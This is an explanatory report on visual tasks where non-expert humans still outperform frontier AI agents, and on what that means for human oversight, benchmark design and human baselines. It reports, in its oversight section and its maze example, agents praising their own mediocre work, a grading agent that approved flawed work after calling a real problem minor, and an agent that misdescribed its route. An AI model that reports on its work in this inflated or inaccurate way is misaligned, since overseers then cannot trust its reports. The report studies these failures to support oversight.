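# Where non-expert humans still beat frontier AI agents, and why it matters for oversight

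## What does it mean for a non-expert to beat a frontier agent?

Frontier AI systems, the strongest that exist at a given time, now do intellectual work that very few people can do, but they also make mistakes that almost anyone would notice. One example in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a test built from elementary questions, is a photograph of coffee mugs with the question of how many mugs at the front have no steam rising from them. The answer is four, and models from more than one company get it wrong. The same paper lists recent advances by frontier models, including formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a long-standing question about the equations of fluid flow, and a reported formalization, in the proof-checking software Lean, of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which bears on the distribution of prime numbers.

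People usually call this uneven profile "jagged". A jagged system does some tasks easily but fails at others that look no harder to a person, so success on one task is a poor guide to the next. The image goes back to *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a 2023 paper by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues on how skilled office workers use AI. In *Phrase*, a message to a linguists' mailing list, O'Toole (2026) traces the variant "jagged intelligence" to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in 2024 and thinks the 2023 paper probably inspired it.

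People who give work to an AI system must often decide whether to accept a result they could not have produced themselves. Because AI abilities are jagged, their judgment may still be useful, depending on what people do better than that particular system.

### Models, agents and harnesses

A language model takes in text and writes text in reply. A multimodal model also takes in images, and it is the part of an AI system that "sees". Someone counting mugs without steam looks from mug to mug and goes back to the doubtful ones. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao et al., 2026) explains that current multimodal models, by contrast, convert an image once into a fixed sequence of numerical units called visual tokens. The model may shift its attention among those tokens as it reasons, but it gets no new ones unless something outside the model supplies another image.

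An agent is a model that runs in a loop. It receives a goal, chooses an action such as running a program or clicking a button, gets the result and chooses again, sometimes for hours. The harness is the software that feeds the model inputs, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. One example is Claude Code, which Anthropic's Claude models use to write and run programs. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that a test of an agent always tests the model and the harness together. A frontier agent is one of the strongest current models in a particular harness, so changing the harness can raise or lower its score even if the model stays the same.

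An experiment by an engineer at Anthropic illustrates how much a harness can add. The engineer gave Claude Opus 4.5, working as a single agent, a one-sentence request for a program for making simple video games. The result looked about right, but the games did not work. The engineer then gave the same request to a harness that divided the job among three agents: a planner, a builder, and a tester that clicked through the running program and filed bugs. That run produced playable games, at more than twenty times the cost.

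An agent can read a web page's code, in which every heading, label and button appears as text, or it can take a screenshot and pass the picture to a multimodal model. Anthropic's browser agent can do both. Anthropic says reading the code is quicker but uses many tokens, so it suits summarizing a Wikipedia article, while screenshots suit searching for a laptop case on Amazon, where the page's code is enormous. The field has moved from reading code towards viewing the displayed page, according to *WebHarbor* (2026), a collection of 153 reconstructed websites for training and testing web agents.

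How an agent inspects a page matters a good deal for the mistakes at issue here. Suppose a label is too long for its box and runs off the edge of the screen. The label is complete and correctly spelled in the page's code, so the fault appears only once a browser lays the page out. To catch it, the agent has to view the displayed page at a window size where the label is cut off, and its multimodal model has to notice the fault. Agents can do this. The testing agent in the *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) found two defects by following a button click over time and by viewing the page in a narrow window, and a coding agent then repaired both. But an agent that never views the page at a size where the label is cut off will miss the fault, however good its model is.

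### Non-experts and human baselines

In this report, a non-expert is an ordinary adult with no training in the task or its field. The term is relative to the task, so a radiologist is a non-expert in web design.

To show that non-experts do better than an AI system, someone has to test both on the same items. The score people reach under stated conditions is the human baseline. Zhang and colleagues took theirs from three people, who each worked through all 85 test items alone, on a web page, at their own pace. Both the people and the models had to match the correct final answer exactly. The three people scored 94.1%, 96.5% and 97.6%, averaging about 34 seconds per item. Three people are too few to show how the adult population would do, but their scores do show that a person can solve the items just by looking. The items, such as following a rope through a tangle or counting patches of grassland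 in an aerial photograph, require no specialist knowledge.

### What "beat" can mean

The weakest claim is that people beat the bare model, which gets a question and an image and must answer without tools. On the test by Zhang and colleagues, people averaged 96.1%, while the best of six models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, solved 10.6% of the items. Claude Fable 5, which was near the top of most rankings for reasoning and programming at the time, solved 3.5%. These figures date from July 2026 and may overstate the current gap, since both models now have successors.

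Beating an agent is a different claim from beating a bare model, and the same study shows how much the results can differ. Zhang and colleagues gave the items to three coding agents, which could crop and enlarge the image, write programs to pick out regions by brightness or colour, and count what the programs found. Claude Fable 5 rose from 3.5% to 50.6% and GPT-5.5 from 10.6% to 37.6%, so anyone choosing between them on their bare-model scores would have picked the worse agent. The human lead shrank from 85 points to about 45 over the best agent. People still scored higher with much less effort, while the agents needed 12 to 15 minutes and between $2.74 and $7.63 of computing per item. A result about a bare model is therefore at best a hint about an agent, and many of the published comparisons with people, including *Humanity's First Exam*, test models without any harness.

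Another claim is that people notice faults in work that an agent has reported as finished. Here the person reviews the work but does not attempt the task. *WebHarbor* provides the clearest recent example. In a pilot study of 26 websites that coding agents had rebuilt, 13 had visual defects, such as images that did not match their descriptions, and 14 had broken or shallow interactions, such as buttons that did nothing when clicked. The agents often overlooked such problems during long builds, while human reviewers found them readily. The project then added two or three rounds of human review per site to its process, each taking one to two hours.

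This evidence is weaker than the evidence on rope tangles and aerial photographs. The reviewers were volunteers listed among the paper's authors, and they knew what the sites were for and had the originals to compare. Nobody gave the same pages to an untrained person and to an agent told to look for faults, and counted what each found. So the pilot shows that people caught what the builders had left behind, but not that an ordinary adult would inspect the pages better than an AI. There are many direct comparisons with people on visual perception but few on layout faults, which are defects visible in a displayed page or screen, such as overlapping boxes or cut-off text. It would be a mistake to use the strong results on visual perception in place of the missing results on layout faults.

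These claims also don't follow from one another. A person who could not write a line of the code can see that a button does nothing. Someone who counts objects in photographs far better than any model may find nothing wrong with a finished spreadsheet, because its errors are hidden in the formulas. Some cases do support more than one of the claims. One agent that Zhang and colleagues tested had to find the path through a hedge maze. Its program mistook a shadowed stretch of hedge for open corridor and drew a route straight through it. The agent had the drawing available but submitted the wrong answer anyway, though a glance at the drawing would have been enough to reject it.

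### Oversight and the human check

Oversight is how people keep track of what an AI system does and retain the power to correct or stop it. Under the EU's AI Act, as the European Commission's *Article 14* page summarizes it, people must be able to monitor a high-risk system, interpret its output and override it. They must also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without examining it enough. According to the dates attached to the text of *Article 14*, these duties start on 2 December 2027 for one group of high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for another.

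A human check is a point in an agent's work at which a person inspects the result and can stop it or send it back. Such a check depends on noticing faults in finished work, so the claim about that skill matters most for oversight. The checker receives a result, usually with a message that the job is done, and has to find out whether it is, rather than compete with the agent. Anthropic's guide to testing agents illustrates the difference between the message and the outcome with a flight booking. The agent may write that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database.

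The message deserves little weight by itself. The Anthropic engineer who built the game maker found that agents asked to grade their own work tend to praise it confidently even when a human observer would call it mediocre, most of all in design, where no test gives a yes-or-no answer. Giving the grading to a separate agent helped after several rounds of adjustment. In early runs, the grading agent would find a real problem, argue that it was minor and approve the work. Even after the adjustments, it missed small layout issues and some awkward interactions. The observer was a professional, so the episode does not show how well laypeople would judge the work, although noticing that a game character does not respond to the keyboard takes no training.

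Even if agents took over code review entirely, it might still be worth having a person look at the finished web page. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that human review of software is on its way out. A human reviewer reads the lines that changed, while an agent can work with the whole file, the tests and the history of every function at once, and can fix what it finds at any hour. The case is strong for the defects the paper lists, which are errors of correctness, weak security, slow performance and breaches of style, but none of these concerns how a page looks. *WebWorld* (2026), a system in which a browser checks and helps repair web pages, relies on tests that the browser can run. No such test exists for what the paper calls genuinely perceptual defects, so for those the system falls back on the noisy judgment of a vision model.

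### What is not at issue

Trained specialists still outperform AI systems on some tasks, but those cases are outside the scope of this question. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), better known as Humanity's Last Exam, collects problems at the edge of human knowledge. If a specialist solves one that a model fails, that is a reason to consult the specialist, but it doesn't show what an untrained checker can contribute.

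The definition also excludes tasks that agents fail when no person has taken the same test. Even if a task sounds easy, people might fail it too, because the test itself may be faulty. Anthropic warns that when a frontier model fails every one of many attempts at a task, the most likely explanation is that the task is broken, for instance because it is graded on something missing from the instructions. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5.5 scored zero on 11 of the 17 kinds of task. Those zeros would be suspect without a human baseline, but three people solved nearly all of the same items, so the zeros count as evidence about the model.

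## How is the gap measured, and how far can the numbers be trusted?

A language model can answer a question correctly once and get it wrong the next time. The software that runs it normally picks each word partly at random, and some variation remains even with the randomness switched off. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) tested four models twice, with identical settings, on 6,596 phrasings of school arithmetic problems. Between 1.2% and 2.3% of the outcomes changed between right and wrong. Testers therefore have to decide how many times to ask each question and how to combine the answers, and the same model can look nearly perfect or quite unreliable depending on what they choose.

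### One try, any try, every try

The simplest measure, pass@1, is the share of questions a model gets right on a single try. Pass@k is the share it gets right at least once in k tries, and pass^k is the share it gets right in all k. If a model has probability p of getting a certain question right, and each try is independent of the others, the values for that question are:

- pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k
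- pass^k = p^k

The score on the whole test is the average over the questions. More tries can only raise pass@k and can only lower pass^k.

Testers do not know p. Instead they ask the question n times, count the c correct answers, and work out what would happen if they drew k of the n answers at random. With C(n, k) standing for the number of ways to choose k things from n, the usual estimates are:

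- pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
- pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Suppose a model answers a question six times and gets it right five times. Its pass@1 is 83%. Its pass@4, the chance that at least one of four answers picked from the six is right, is 100%, because only one answer is wrong. Its pass^4, the chance that all four are right, is 33%, because only five of the 15 ways to pick four answers leave out the wrong one.

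The measures can also rank two models differently. For example, models A and B could both have a pass@1 of 90%, but model A has a 90% chance of getting each question right on any attempt, while model B always gets the same 90% of questions right and always fails the rest.

| | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 99.99% | 65.6% |
| Model B | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Model A is the better choice if a person can recognise a right answer and ask again after a wrong one. If people will use the answers without checking them, Model B is better, especially if they know which questions it fails.

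Real models differ in this way too. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) tested agents that diagnose software system failures, running each agent three times with a weaker model, Luna, and three times with a stronger one, Sol. Switching from Luna to Sol raised pass@3, the share of cases solved at least once in three runs, by only 2 to 7 points. But the share solved in some runs and not in others fell from 32–36% to 7–8%, so the share solved in every run must have risen by at least 26 points. A buyer who compared the models only on pass@3 would miss most of this improvement.

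The same experiment shows that a single run can mislead. With Luna, the coding agent Codex scored 62%, 69% and 76% on its three runs, while a rival agent that used SQL, a database language, scored between 66% and 71%. A tester who ran each agent once could have put either of them ahead. *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026), which deals with data analysis, repeated each prompt about 100 times and found patterns of instability that a single run cannot show.

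Even strong agents fall short of full consistency on technical work. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models, each in two harnesses, on 17 programming tasks in engineering simulation and ran every task five times. The highest pass^3 was 78.8%, for Claude Opus 5 in the OpenHands harness. Because these are specialist tasks, the results don't show a gap with untrained people, but they do show that agents can be inconsistent on more than trick questions.

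### Humanity's First Exam

Kelly and colleagues built Humanity's First Exam, released by Google DeepMind in November 2026, to measure consistency on questions that most people can answer. They assembled 500 trial prompts, starting with social-media posts that showed elementary mistakes by new models and adding other lists of failures. They sorted the prompts into 23 narrow skills, such as counting objects or naming colours, and wrote new questions, which they call seeds, for each skill.

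Each seed had to test only one skill, and at least one of five models had to get it wrong at least once in four tries. The models were two versions of Google's Gemini 3.1, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Reviewers also had to agree that the task was easy to explain, that a person could solve it without expertise, and that a failure by a frontier model would look absurd. In all, 321 seeds passed, and 136 families made it into the final exam.

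Each family consists of one seed and three variants. The variants change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). In total, there are 544 prompts, 316 with an image and 228 with text only. Eighteen models answered every prompt six times, without web search or code execution. Kelly and colleagues left tools out so that the results would reflect the model and not a harness.

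The strictest measure is family pass^4. A model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly on all four attempts, for 16 correct answers out of 16. Family pass@4 is more lenient and gives credit if the model succeeds within four attempts.

The top five models scored between 96% and 98% on pass@1 and 100% on family pass@4, but averaged 85.8% on family pass^4. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with 97.8% on pass@1 and 92.4% on family pass^4. Faisal also reports family pass^4 scores of 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon, 73.7% for Claude Fable 5.2, and 18.6% for the weakest of the 18 models.

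Family pass^4 requires sixteen right answers. If a model gets 97% of its answers right and its errors fall at random, its chance of getting all sixteen right is 0.97^16, or about 61%. The observed average of 85.8% is about 24 points higher, which suggests that the errors are not random.

The explanation is that the errors cluster in a few families. With 16 answers in each of 136 families, there are 2,176 answers, and at 97% accuracy about 65 are wrong. If those errors were scattered at random, they would affect about 52 families, usually with one error each. A score of 85.8% means that only about 19 families contain errors, with an average of three or four each. The leading models therefore handle most of these families without error and repeatedly make mistakes in a few.

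Clustering helps anyone who checks a model's work, provided the weak spots are recognisable, because the checker can look there first. It helps less on a long job with many different steps. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, points out that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy can still fail most multi-step tasks if the errors add up. At 97% accuracy per step, and with independent errors, the chance of getting every step right drops below one half at the 23rd step.

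Small differences in the ranking deserve little weight. Kelly and colleagues computed their margins of error by redrawing the set of families at random 10,000 times and recording how much the score changed. With only 136 families, a score near 90% has a margin of error of about five points either way, so a lead of two or three points could easily be luck.

In the exam's best-known finding, 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception. Misjudged positions, directions and paths made up 31%, and miscounted objects 23%. These percentages depend partly on the exam's content, since 58% of the prompts contain an image. On a test with fewer images, the same models would have made a smaller share of visual errors. But their error rate was also about twice as high on prompts with an image as on prompts without one. Kelly and colleagues also found that giving the models more time to reason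 helped far less with images than with text.

### Why failure rates on a test do not carry over to daily work

Kelly and colleagues kept a seed only if some model had failed it. This is a reasonable way to find weaknesses, since a question that every model always answers correctly would reveal none. But it means the exam cannot show how often models fail on elementary tasks in general. Measuring that would require a random sample of the tasks people give models, including the many that nobody would think of posting online.

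How much such a filter distorts the results depends on how strict it is. Five models tried each candidate question four times, and one error in those 20 attempts was enough to keep the question. If all five models get a question right 97% of the time, and their errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is still 46%. At 99% accuracy, it is 18%. The filter therefore let through many questions that models nearly always answer correctly, which helps explain how models can score 97% on an exam made up of questions that models got wrong.

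Humanity's Last Exam, the test of expert knowledge, used a much harsher filter. Its organisers first tried every question on leading models and rejected any that a model could answer. The University of Sydney (2026) gives this as the reason early scores looked so unlike those on other tests. Chatbots were scoring above 90% on popular tests at the time. The low scores on the new exam were partly a result of how it was built, so they were a poor measure of how much models knew about chemistry or history. The maintainers of an updated version continued this selection in September 2026 by replacing some easy questions with harder ones, according to Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* page.

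Selection can also make a gap look smaller than it is. The five models used to screen the seeds for Humanity's First Exam date from June 2026 or earlier, while the models at the top of the results are newer. If the newer models have weaknesses that the older ones lacked, the filter could not have picked out questions that expose them. The competition that accompanies the exam may turn up some of these questions. It offers $50,000 in prizes to members of the public who submit everyday questions that current models get wrong, though entrants will also be choosing questions because a model failed.

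Another problem is that public test questions can end up in later models' training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) found signs that this had happened to 13.8% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test covering dozens of school and university subjects. When the researchers reworded questions, six models' scores fell by 7.0 percentage points on average, and by 19.8 in law. People who had learned the subject would presumably lose fewer points from rewording.

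Humanity's First Exam has two defences against this. Its variants penalise a model that has only memorised one version of a question, and 432 of the 544 prompts are private. However, this means outsiders can check only the other 112 for ambiguous wording or wrong answer keys. With this scoring, one bad prompt is enough to make a model fail a whole family. If it is unclear whether a faint wisp above a mug counts as steam, a model may answer "four" on one try and "three" on the next, and will be scored as unreliable because of a flaw in the question.

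*Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) points out that a reliability estimate is only as good as the reference answers behind it and the inputs used to obtain it. In one of its examples, GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, produced valid plans for 40 of 100 block-stacking puzzles. That result supports a reliability estimate of 0.40 for similar puzzles, but it is little evidence of how well the model would plan a delivery route.

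A test built from cases where models failed can show that a weakness exists and how models compare on the same questions. But to estimate how many of an agent's reports will contain a counting error this month, a manager needs someone to check a random sample of those reports.

### How good are the human scores?

The final version of Humanity's First Exam includes only seeds that at least three of four human raters answered correctly. According to Faisal, the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8%, also on a single attempt.

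If the average covers the 136 final seeds, it corresponds to 494 right answers out of 544, which would mean that all four raters solved 86 of the seeds and three of the four solved each of the other 50. The comparison with the models' 97.8% is not exact, because that figure covers the variants as well as the seeds. Even so, these figures don't suggest that an ordinary person would outscore the best models on this exam. The exam also dropped questions that too many raters failed, which raised the human average.

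Models also face a stricter standard than people on the exam. A seed counts as solvable if three people out of four get it right once, while a model must be right 16 times out of 16. A person with 90.8% accuracy and random errors would complete only 21% of the families. Real people's errors probably cluster too, so the true figure would be higher, but it is hard to measure because a person who sees the same question four times remembers the earlier answer, whereas a model starts afresh each time.

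The exam is still useful. When a rater miscounts the mugs, the likely cause is haste, and a second person would probably catch the mistake. This matters for oversight because it involves a person checking an existing answer. The exam supports the claim that models make some errors most people would notice, but not the broader claim that people do better than frontier models on elementary questions.

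Requiring people to solve each test item is different from reporting their average score, which doesn't show how failures are spread across items. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all failed to solve a simple test* describes a set of abstract puzzles, designed to be easy for people and hard for AI, on which more than 400 people averaged 60%, far above any model at the time. That average could mean that most people could solve most of the puzzles, or that nearly everyone failed the same two in five. Checking each item would show which is true. It also catches broken questions, which people fail along with the models.

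The precision of the check depends on the number of raters. A panel of four can weed out questions that hardly anyone can solve, but it cannot guarantee that nearly everyone can solve those that remain. If at least three of the four raters must answer correctly, a question that only 60% of adults can answer has a 48% chance of being included, and one that 90% can answer has a 5% chance of being rejected.

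Many human baselines come from similarly small groups. Zhang and colleagues tested three people on their visual puzzles, and SimpleBench, a set of trick questions about everyday situations, tested nine. With so few people, one careless or unusually gifted participant can move the average by several points.

Results from larger groups still depend on who took part. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) discusses ReliabilityBench, a test taken by 189 residents of the United States and the United Kingdom. They were between 19 and 78 years old, and 64% were women. The published data do not include individual results, so nobody can work out how people over 60 or people without a degree did. That is a serious omission for a claim about "ordinary adults". Researchers' students and colleagues are easy to recruit, but they are likely to be better than average at puzzles on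 a screen.

Working conditions also affect human scores. A fixed payment per question gives people a reason to hurry, while a bonus for correct answers gives them a reason to check their work. With a time limit, a counting test can end up measuring how fast people count rather than whether they can. Participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues worked at their own pace, which is suitable for measuring what people can do, but a reviewer who has to approve 200 pages in a morning will not do as well. Participants who work from home may also ask a chatbot, in which case the human baseline partly measures AI performance.

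The gap also depends on whether the model is compared with the average person or the best one. The choice hardly matters in that study, where the three people scored within four points of one another. It can matter a great deal in a large and varied group, because the top score tends to rise as the group grows. Counting a question as solved if anyone in the group solved it inflates the human result further. This is the human equivalent of pass@k, so comparing it with a model's pass@1 or pass^k would unfairly favor the humans.

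Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Recommendations and Reporting Checklist for Rigorous & Transparent Human Baselines in Model Evaluations*, drew up a checklist from the literature on measurement and applied it to 115 published human baselines. They concluded that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure differences between people and models robustly, even though developers often rely on them to claim "super-human" performance.

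*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge, contains similar requirements. Developers should report how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. They should also report any differences between the human and model versions of the test. If they summarise the human scores with a measure other than the average or the one used for the model, they should explain why. Developers who have no human baseline should give the reason. The standard concerns expert knowledge, but all of these requirements would also make sense for tests of simple tasks such as counting mugs.

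*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared reports on three frontier models from spring 2025 with the standard, and all three fell short. Each included some of the recommended details, but many details appeared inconsistently and a few were missing from all three reports.

These weaknesses matter less when the gap is large. The people Zhang and colleagues tested led the best agent by about 45 points, and different participants or a stricter time limit are unlikely to erase that lead. On Humanity's First Exam, the best model leads the average rater by seven points on a single attempt, and a more careful group of raters might close that gap or reverse it.

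## Which visual judgments do ordinary people make better than agents?

Visual errors made up 73% of the wrong answers on Humanity's First Exam, but the best models outscored the human raters. People have a much clearer lead on images that nobody can take in at a glance, such as a tangle of cables where you have to trace one cable and go back if you lose it. Vision researchers call this active observation, and Zhang and colleagues built ActiveVision to test whether multimodal models can do it.

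### Scanning, tracing and comparing

ActiveVision has 17 tasks in three families, with five items per task. In the five scanning tasks, the solver must find everything of one kind, such as the separate loops in a heap of rope. In the five tracing tasks, the solver follows a line or a trail of arrows and reports where it ends or what it passes. The other seven are comparing tasks, such as counting the fabric patches whose outline matches a template, or finding the segments that differ between two nearly identical traces.

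A computer program first drew each image, choosing the positions, shapes and curves at random and recording the right answer. OpenAI's image generator GPT-image-2 then turned the drawing into something like a photograph, so that loops became ropes on driftwood and chains of arrows became stones linked by footprints. The random geometry makes it hard to solve an item from a verbal summary. For example, twenty scattered dots have 190 pairwise relations, too many for a sentence or two to capture.

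The image generator might have spoiled some items by adding a crossing or merging two loops. The human scores suggest this was rare, since the three participants gave 245 right answers out of 255. They made four mistakes in scanning, six in comparing, and none in 75 attempts at tracing.

GPT-5.5, the best bare model, solved nine of the 85 items (10.6%), and Claude Fable 5 solved three (3.5%). With so few items, the 95% intervals (the ranges of true success rates that fit the results reasonably well) are wide, running from about 6% to 19% for GPT-5.5 and from about 1% to 10% for Claude Fable 5. The intervals overlap, so the test doesn't show which of these models sees better, but both are far below the human average of 96.1%.

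Scores on single tasks are much less informative, because each task has only five items. GPT-5.5 scored zero on 11 of the 17 tasks, but a model that could solve one item in five would still fail all five about a third of the time. GPT-5.5's best result, three out of five on finding copies of a dot pattern, is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 15% to 95%. There are too few items to rank the tasks by difficulty. Even the task families are hard to separate for the bare model, which solved three of 25 items in scanning, one of 25 in tracing and five of 35 in comparing.

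### How the models went wrong

Zhang and colleagues pooled the wrong answers from 18 runs of five models at different levels of reasoning effort, which makes those answers more informative than the task scores. The models tended to undercount, and they missed a larger share of the items in more crowded pictures. When tracing, they usually went wrong within the first one or two steps. On the three tasks where the answer is an ordered list of things passed along a route, no run produced a complete and correct list.

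Two of the tasks require naming the cells or segments that differ between two panels, and the models mostly reported that nothing differed. Depending on the run, they missed 73% to 100% of the real differences and raised false alarms on at most 21% of the identical parts. At its three highest effort settings, GPT-5.5 answered "none" on nearly every item, so it missed every difference and never raised a false alarm. A checker like that is worthless because it would report no differences whether or not there were any.

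More reasoning hardly helped. Raising GPT-5.5 from no reasoning to its highest setting multiplied the cost per item nearly a hundredfold and lifted its score from 2.4% to 10.6%. GPT-5.5 also scored 2.4% when it got the questions without the pictures. With Claude Fable 5, spending 31 times as much per item did not raise its score.

### What agents gain by writing code

The agents that could write and run programs did much better. Claude Code running Claude Fable 5 solved 50.6% and Codex running GPT-5.5 solved 37.6%, though Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.8 solved only 24.7%. The best agent's 95% interval, about 40% to 61%, is still far below the human scores. That agent took almost 20 hours and $649 to finish the test, while each person took 31 to 69 minutes.

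The gain was largest on tasks where a short program could measure the image. On the comparing tasks, an agent can cut out the template and measure it and each candidate in the same way. The three agents solved between 43% and 66% of those items. Tracing was harder to turn into a calculation. Of the 25 tracing items, Codex solved one, and Claude Code solved three with Opus 4.8 and ten with Fable 5. No agent solved any of the five items that involve counting tangled loops, while all three people solved all five.

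The hedge maze described earlier shows how an agent can miss an error when it checks its own work. The task was to find which two of the maze's lettered openings a path connects. Claude Code first had a program convert the picture to white hedges and black corridors, but the program marked a shadowed part of one hedge black. The agent inspected this simplified map and wrote that it showed the structure of the maze well. The program then coloured a connected stretch of black in red, which ran through the false gap and joined opening F to opening D. The agent nevertheless described the route as "never crossing hedge walls" and answered D–F.

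Codex made a less visible mistake when asked to count the enclosed regions in a picture of beads joined by strands on a cobbled surface. In a connected drawing whose lines meet only at the beads, the number of enclosed regions equals strands minus beads, plus one. Codex counted 67 strands and 56 beads and answered 12. The picture has 77 strands and 68 beads, so the right answer is 10. The formula was correct, but the program had confused beads and strands with the cracks between the stones.

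This mistake is harder for a reviewer to catch than the one in the maze. The reviewer would have to notice that the program had missed 12 of the 68 beads, or count the regions again. Counting takes longer, but the three participants did it without a mistake.

### Questions that people find easy by design

The July scores appear to be the latest published for ActiveVision. More recent evidence comes from *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues at ByteDance, 2026), a set of 2,876 short questions about images, grouped by the 21 abilities they test. One question is how many eggs three trays can hold.

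Every question had to pass five checks. It had to be clearly worded, have exactly one right answer, rely on evidence in the image, be solvable by people, and be impossible to answer from the text alone. To test whether people could solve it, three ordinary adults answered separately, each with a 60-second limit. They could zoom in but could not edit the image. All three had to answer correctly, but if one made a mistake on an otherwise sound question, Su and colleagues could keep it after a further independent review.

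Requiring all three people to answer correctly is stricter than requiring three out of four, as Humanity's First Exam does, but a question that 80% of adults get right still has a 51% chance of passing. Su and colleagues report no human score for the finished test, so nobody knows how a new group of adults would do, though they would presumably score somewhat below 100%.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, did best of the eight models. It scored 65.6% on pass@3, meaning it got more than a third of the questions wrong on all three tries. It scored 83.4% on fine-grained discrimination (telling similar things apart) but only 27.5% on counting, where it failed 95 of the 131 questions and no other model did better.

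Su and colleagues removed questions that models already handled well, which inflates the failure rates, as it does with Humanity's First Exam. They don't report which models they used to filter the questions, where they set the threshold or how many questions they dropped. The effect could be large for counting if they removed most of the simple counting questions.

At least one published example also casts doubt on the claim that the questions are easy. It asks how many rings have exactly the same colour as a marked one, and the answer is 106. To finish within 60 seconds, a person would have to count almost two rings per second, unless the layout allows a shortcut such as counting rows. GPT-6 Astra answered 56, 78 and 121. Those answers are poor, and the spread between them is another reason to distrust them, but many people would also get this question wrong.

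Other examples fit the claim much better. A speech bubble in a comic contains the misspelled word "cirto". GPT-6 Astra and three other models each read it three times, and all 12 answers were "grito", the Spanish word for a shout. In another picture, zigzag stripes form the shape of a panda, and the same models answered cat, tiger or fox. A third shows a cartoon fox that faces the viewer but looks to the left. In all 12 answers, the models said it was looking at the viewer.

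HumanSightBench also shows how quickly such results go out of date. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, scored 37.2% overall, 28 points below GPT-6 Astra two months later. Scores on tracing lines rose from 28% to 84%. The benchmark has only 25 tracing questions, but a rise from seven solved to 21 is too large to be luck. ActiveVision's tracing items are probably harder, because they have long routes with many crossings, so a newer model might still do badly on them. Even so, the July scores probably overstate the gap in December. Counting scores rose much less over the same two months, from 10.7% to 27.5%.

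### Why the same model counts well on one test and badly on another

GPT-6 Astra does far better at counting in a broader comparison. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026) ran it and five other models on 55 existing computer vision tests in September 2026. Astra scored 82.7% on counting, compared with 94.0% for people. This result alone suggests that the model miscounts about one picture in six, while its HumanSightBench score suggests that it nearly always miscounts.

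Both results can be true because the tests contain different pictures. Rasheed and colleagues also chose demanding tests, but they did not remove the questions that current models get right. People do better in both, but the size of their lead depends on the pictures. The number of objects probably matters most, since undercounting grew with crowding in ActiveVision. A person who checks an agent's count of five chairs will rarely find an error, but a count of 60 is worth checking.

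Tools reduce the problem but don't remove it. Rasheed and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra counted better when it first marked each object with a point and then counted the marks. In their tests of reading and counting, tools added between 4% and 20% to the cost, which is very little compared with the cost of the ActiveVision agents. Marking also helps a human reviewer, who can look for unmarked objects instead of recounting.

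People have a comparable lead in telling similar images or details apart, scoring 96.5% on tests where GPT-6 Astra scored 86.1%. The next best model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, scored 77.0%, and Claude Fable 5 scored 70.0%, so the value of a human reviewer depends heavily on which model did the work. *VLM-SubtleBench* (2026), an earlier test that focuses on pairs of nearly identical images, also reports a gap between people and models. It dates from March, so it doesn't show how much of that gap GPT-6 Astra has closed.

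### Puzzles for children

The comparison with the most human answers per question is *Baby Vision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026). It drew on textbooks for children under 12 and standard tests of visual development to choose 22 types of puzzle, such as mazes, shadow matching and paper folding. Sixteen adults worked through all 388 questions and averaged 94.1%. In January 2026 the best model, a preview version of Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.7%. GPT-5.2 scored 34.4% and Claude Opus 4.5 14.2%.

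Some of the differences were extreme. People made no mistakes counting stacked blocks, some hidden behind others, while no model got more than 20.5% right. In mazes, people scored 95% and the best model 30%. One puzzle shows a plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core, each joined by a winding line to a coloured bin. Gemini followed the line from the cup, switched to another line where the two crossed, and put the cup and the apple core in each other's bins.

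The adults also made mistakes, scoring 80% on finding two identical figures among many similar ones and 77.8% on working out how an unfolded cube fits together. All of them had at least a bachelor's degree, so a more typical group might have done somewhat worse.

Chen and colleagues also gave 20 of the questions to children aged three, six, ten and twelve, with 20 children in each group and 45 minutes to finish. Most models scored below the average three-year-old. Gemini scored above the three-year-olds but about 20 points below the six-year-olds. The result is fragile because all the children came from one school and, with only 20 questions, each answer is worth five points.

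The 44-point gap between adults and models has since narrowed to at most 26 points. LLM Stats' *BabyVision* page, which collects scores from several sources, lists Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 at 68.5%. The true gap is probably smaller, because the page covers only four models and GPT-6 Astra scored 65.6% on HumanSightBench, against 42.2% for Kimi K2.6. Rasheed and colleagues included the BabyVision questions in their comparison but merged them with other tests, so they report no separate BabyVision score for GPT-6 Astra.

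### Where people no longer lead

Models have caught up with people on several visual tasks that were once hard for software. In the comparison by Rasheed and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra scored 98.1% on reading text in images, and people scored 98.0%. All six models scored higher than people on documents, charts and infographics. GPT-6 Astra also did about as well as people at judging spatial relations in flat images, such as which object is to the left of another, scoring 96.0% to their 95.8%.

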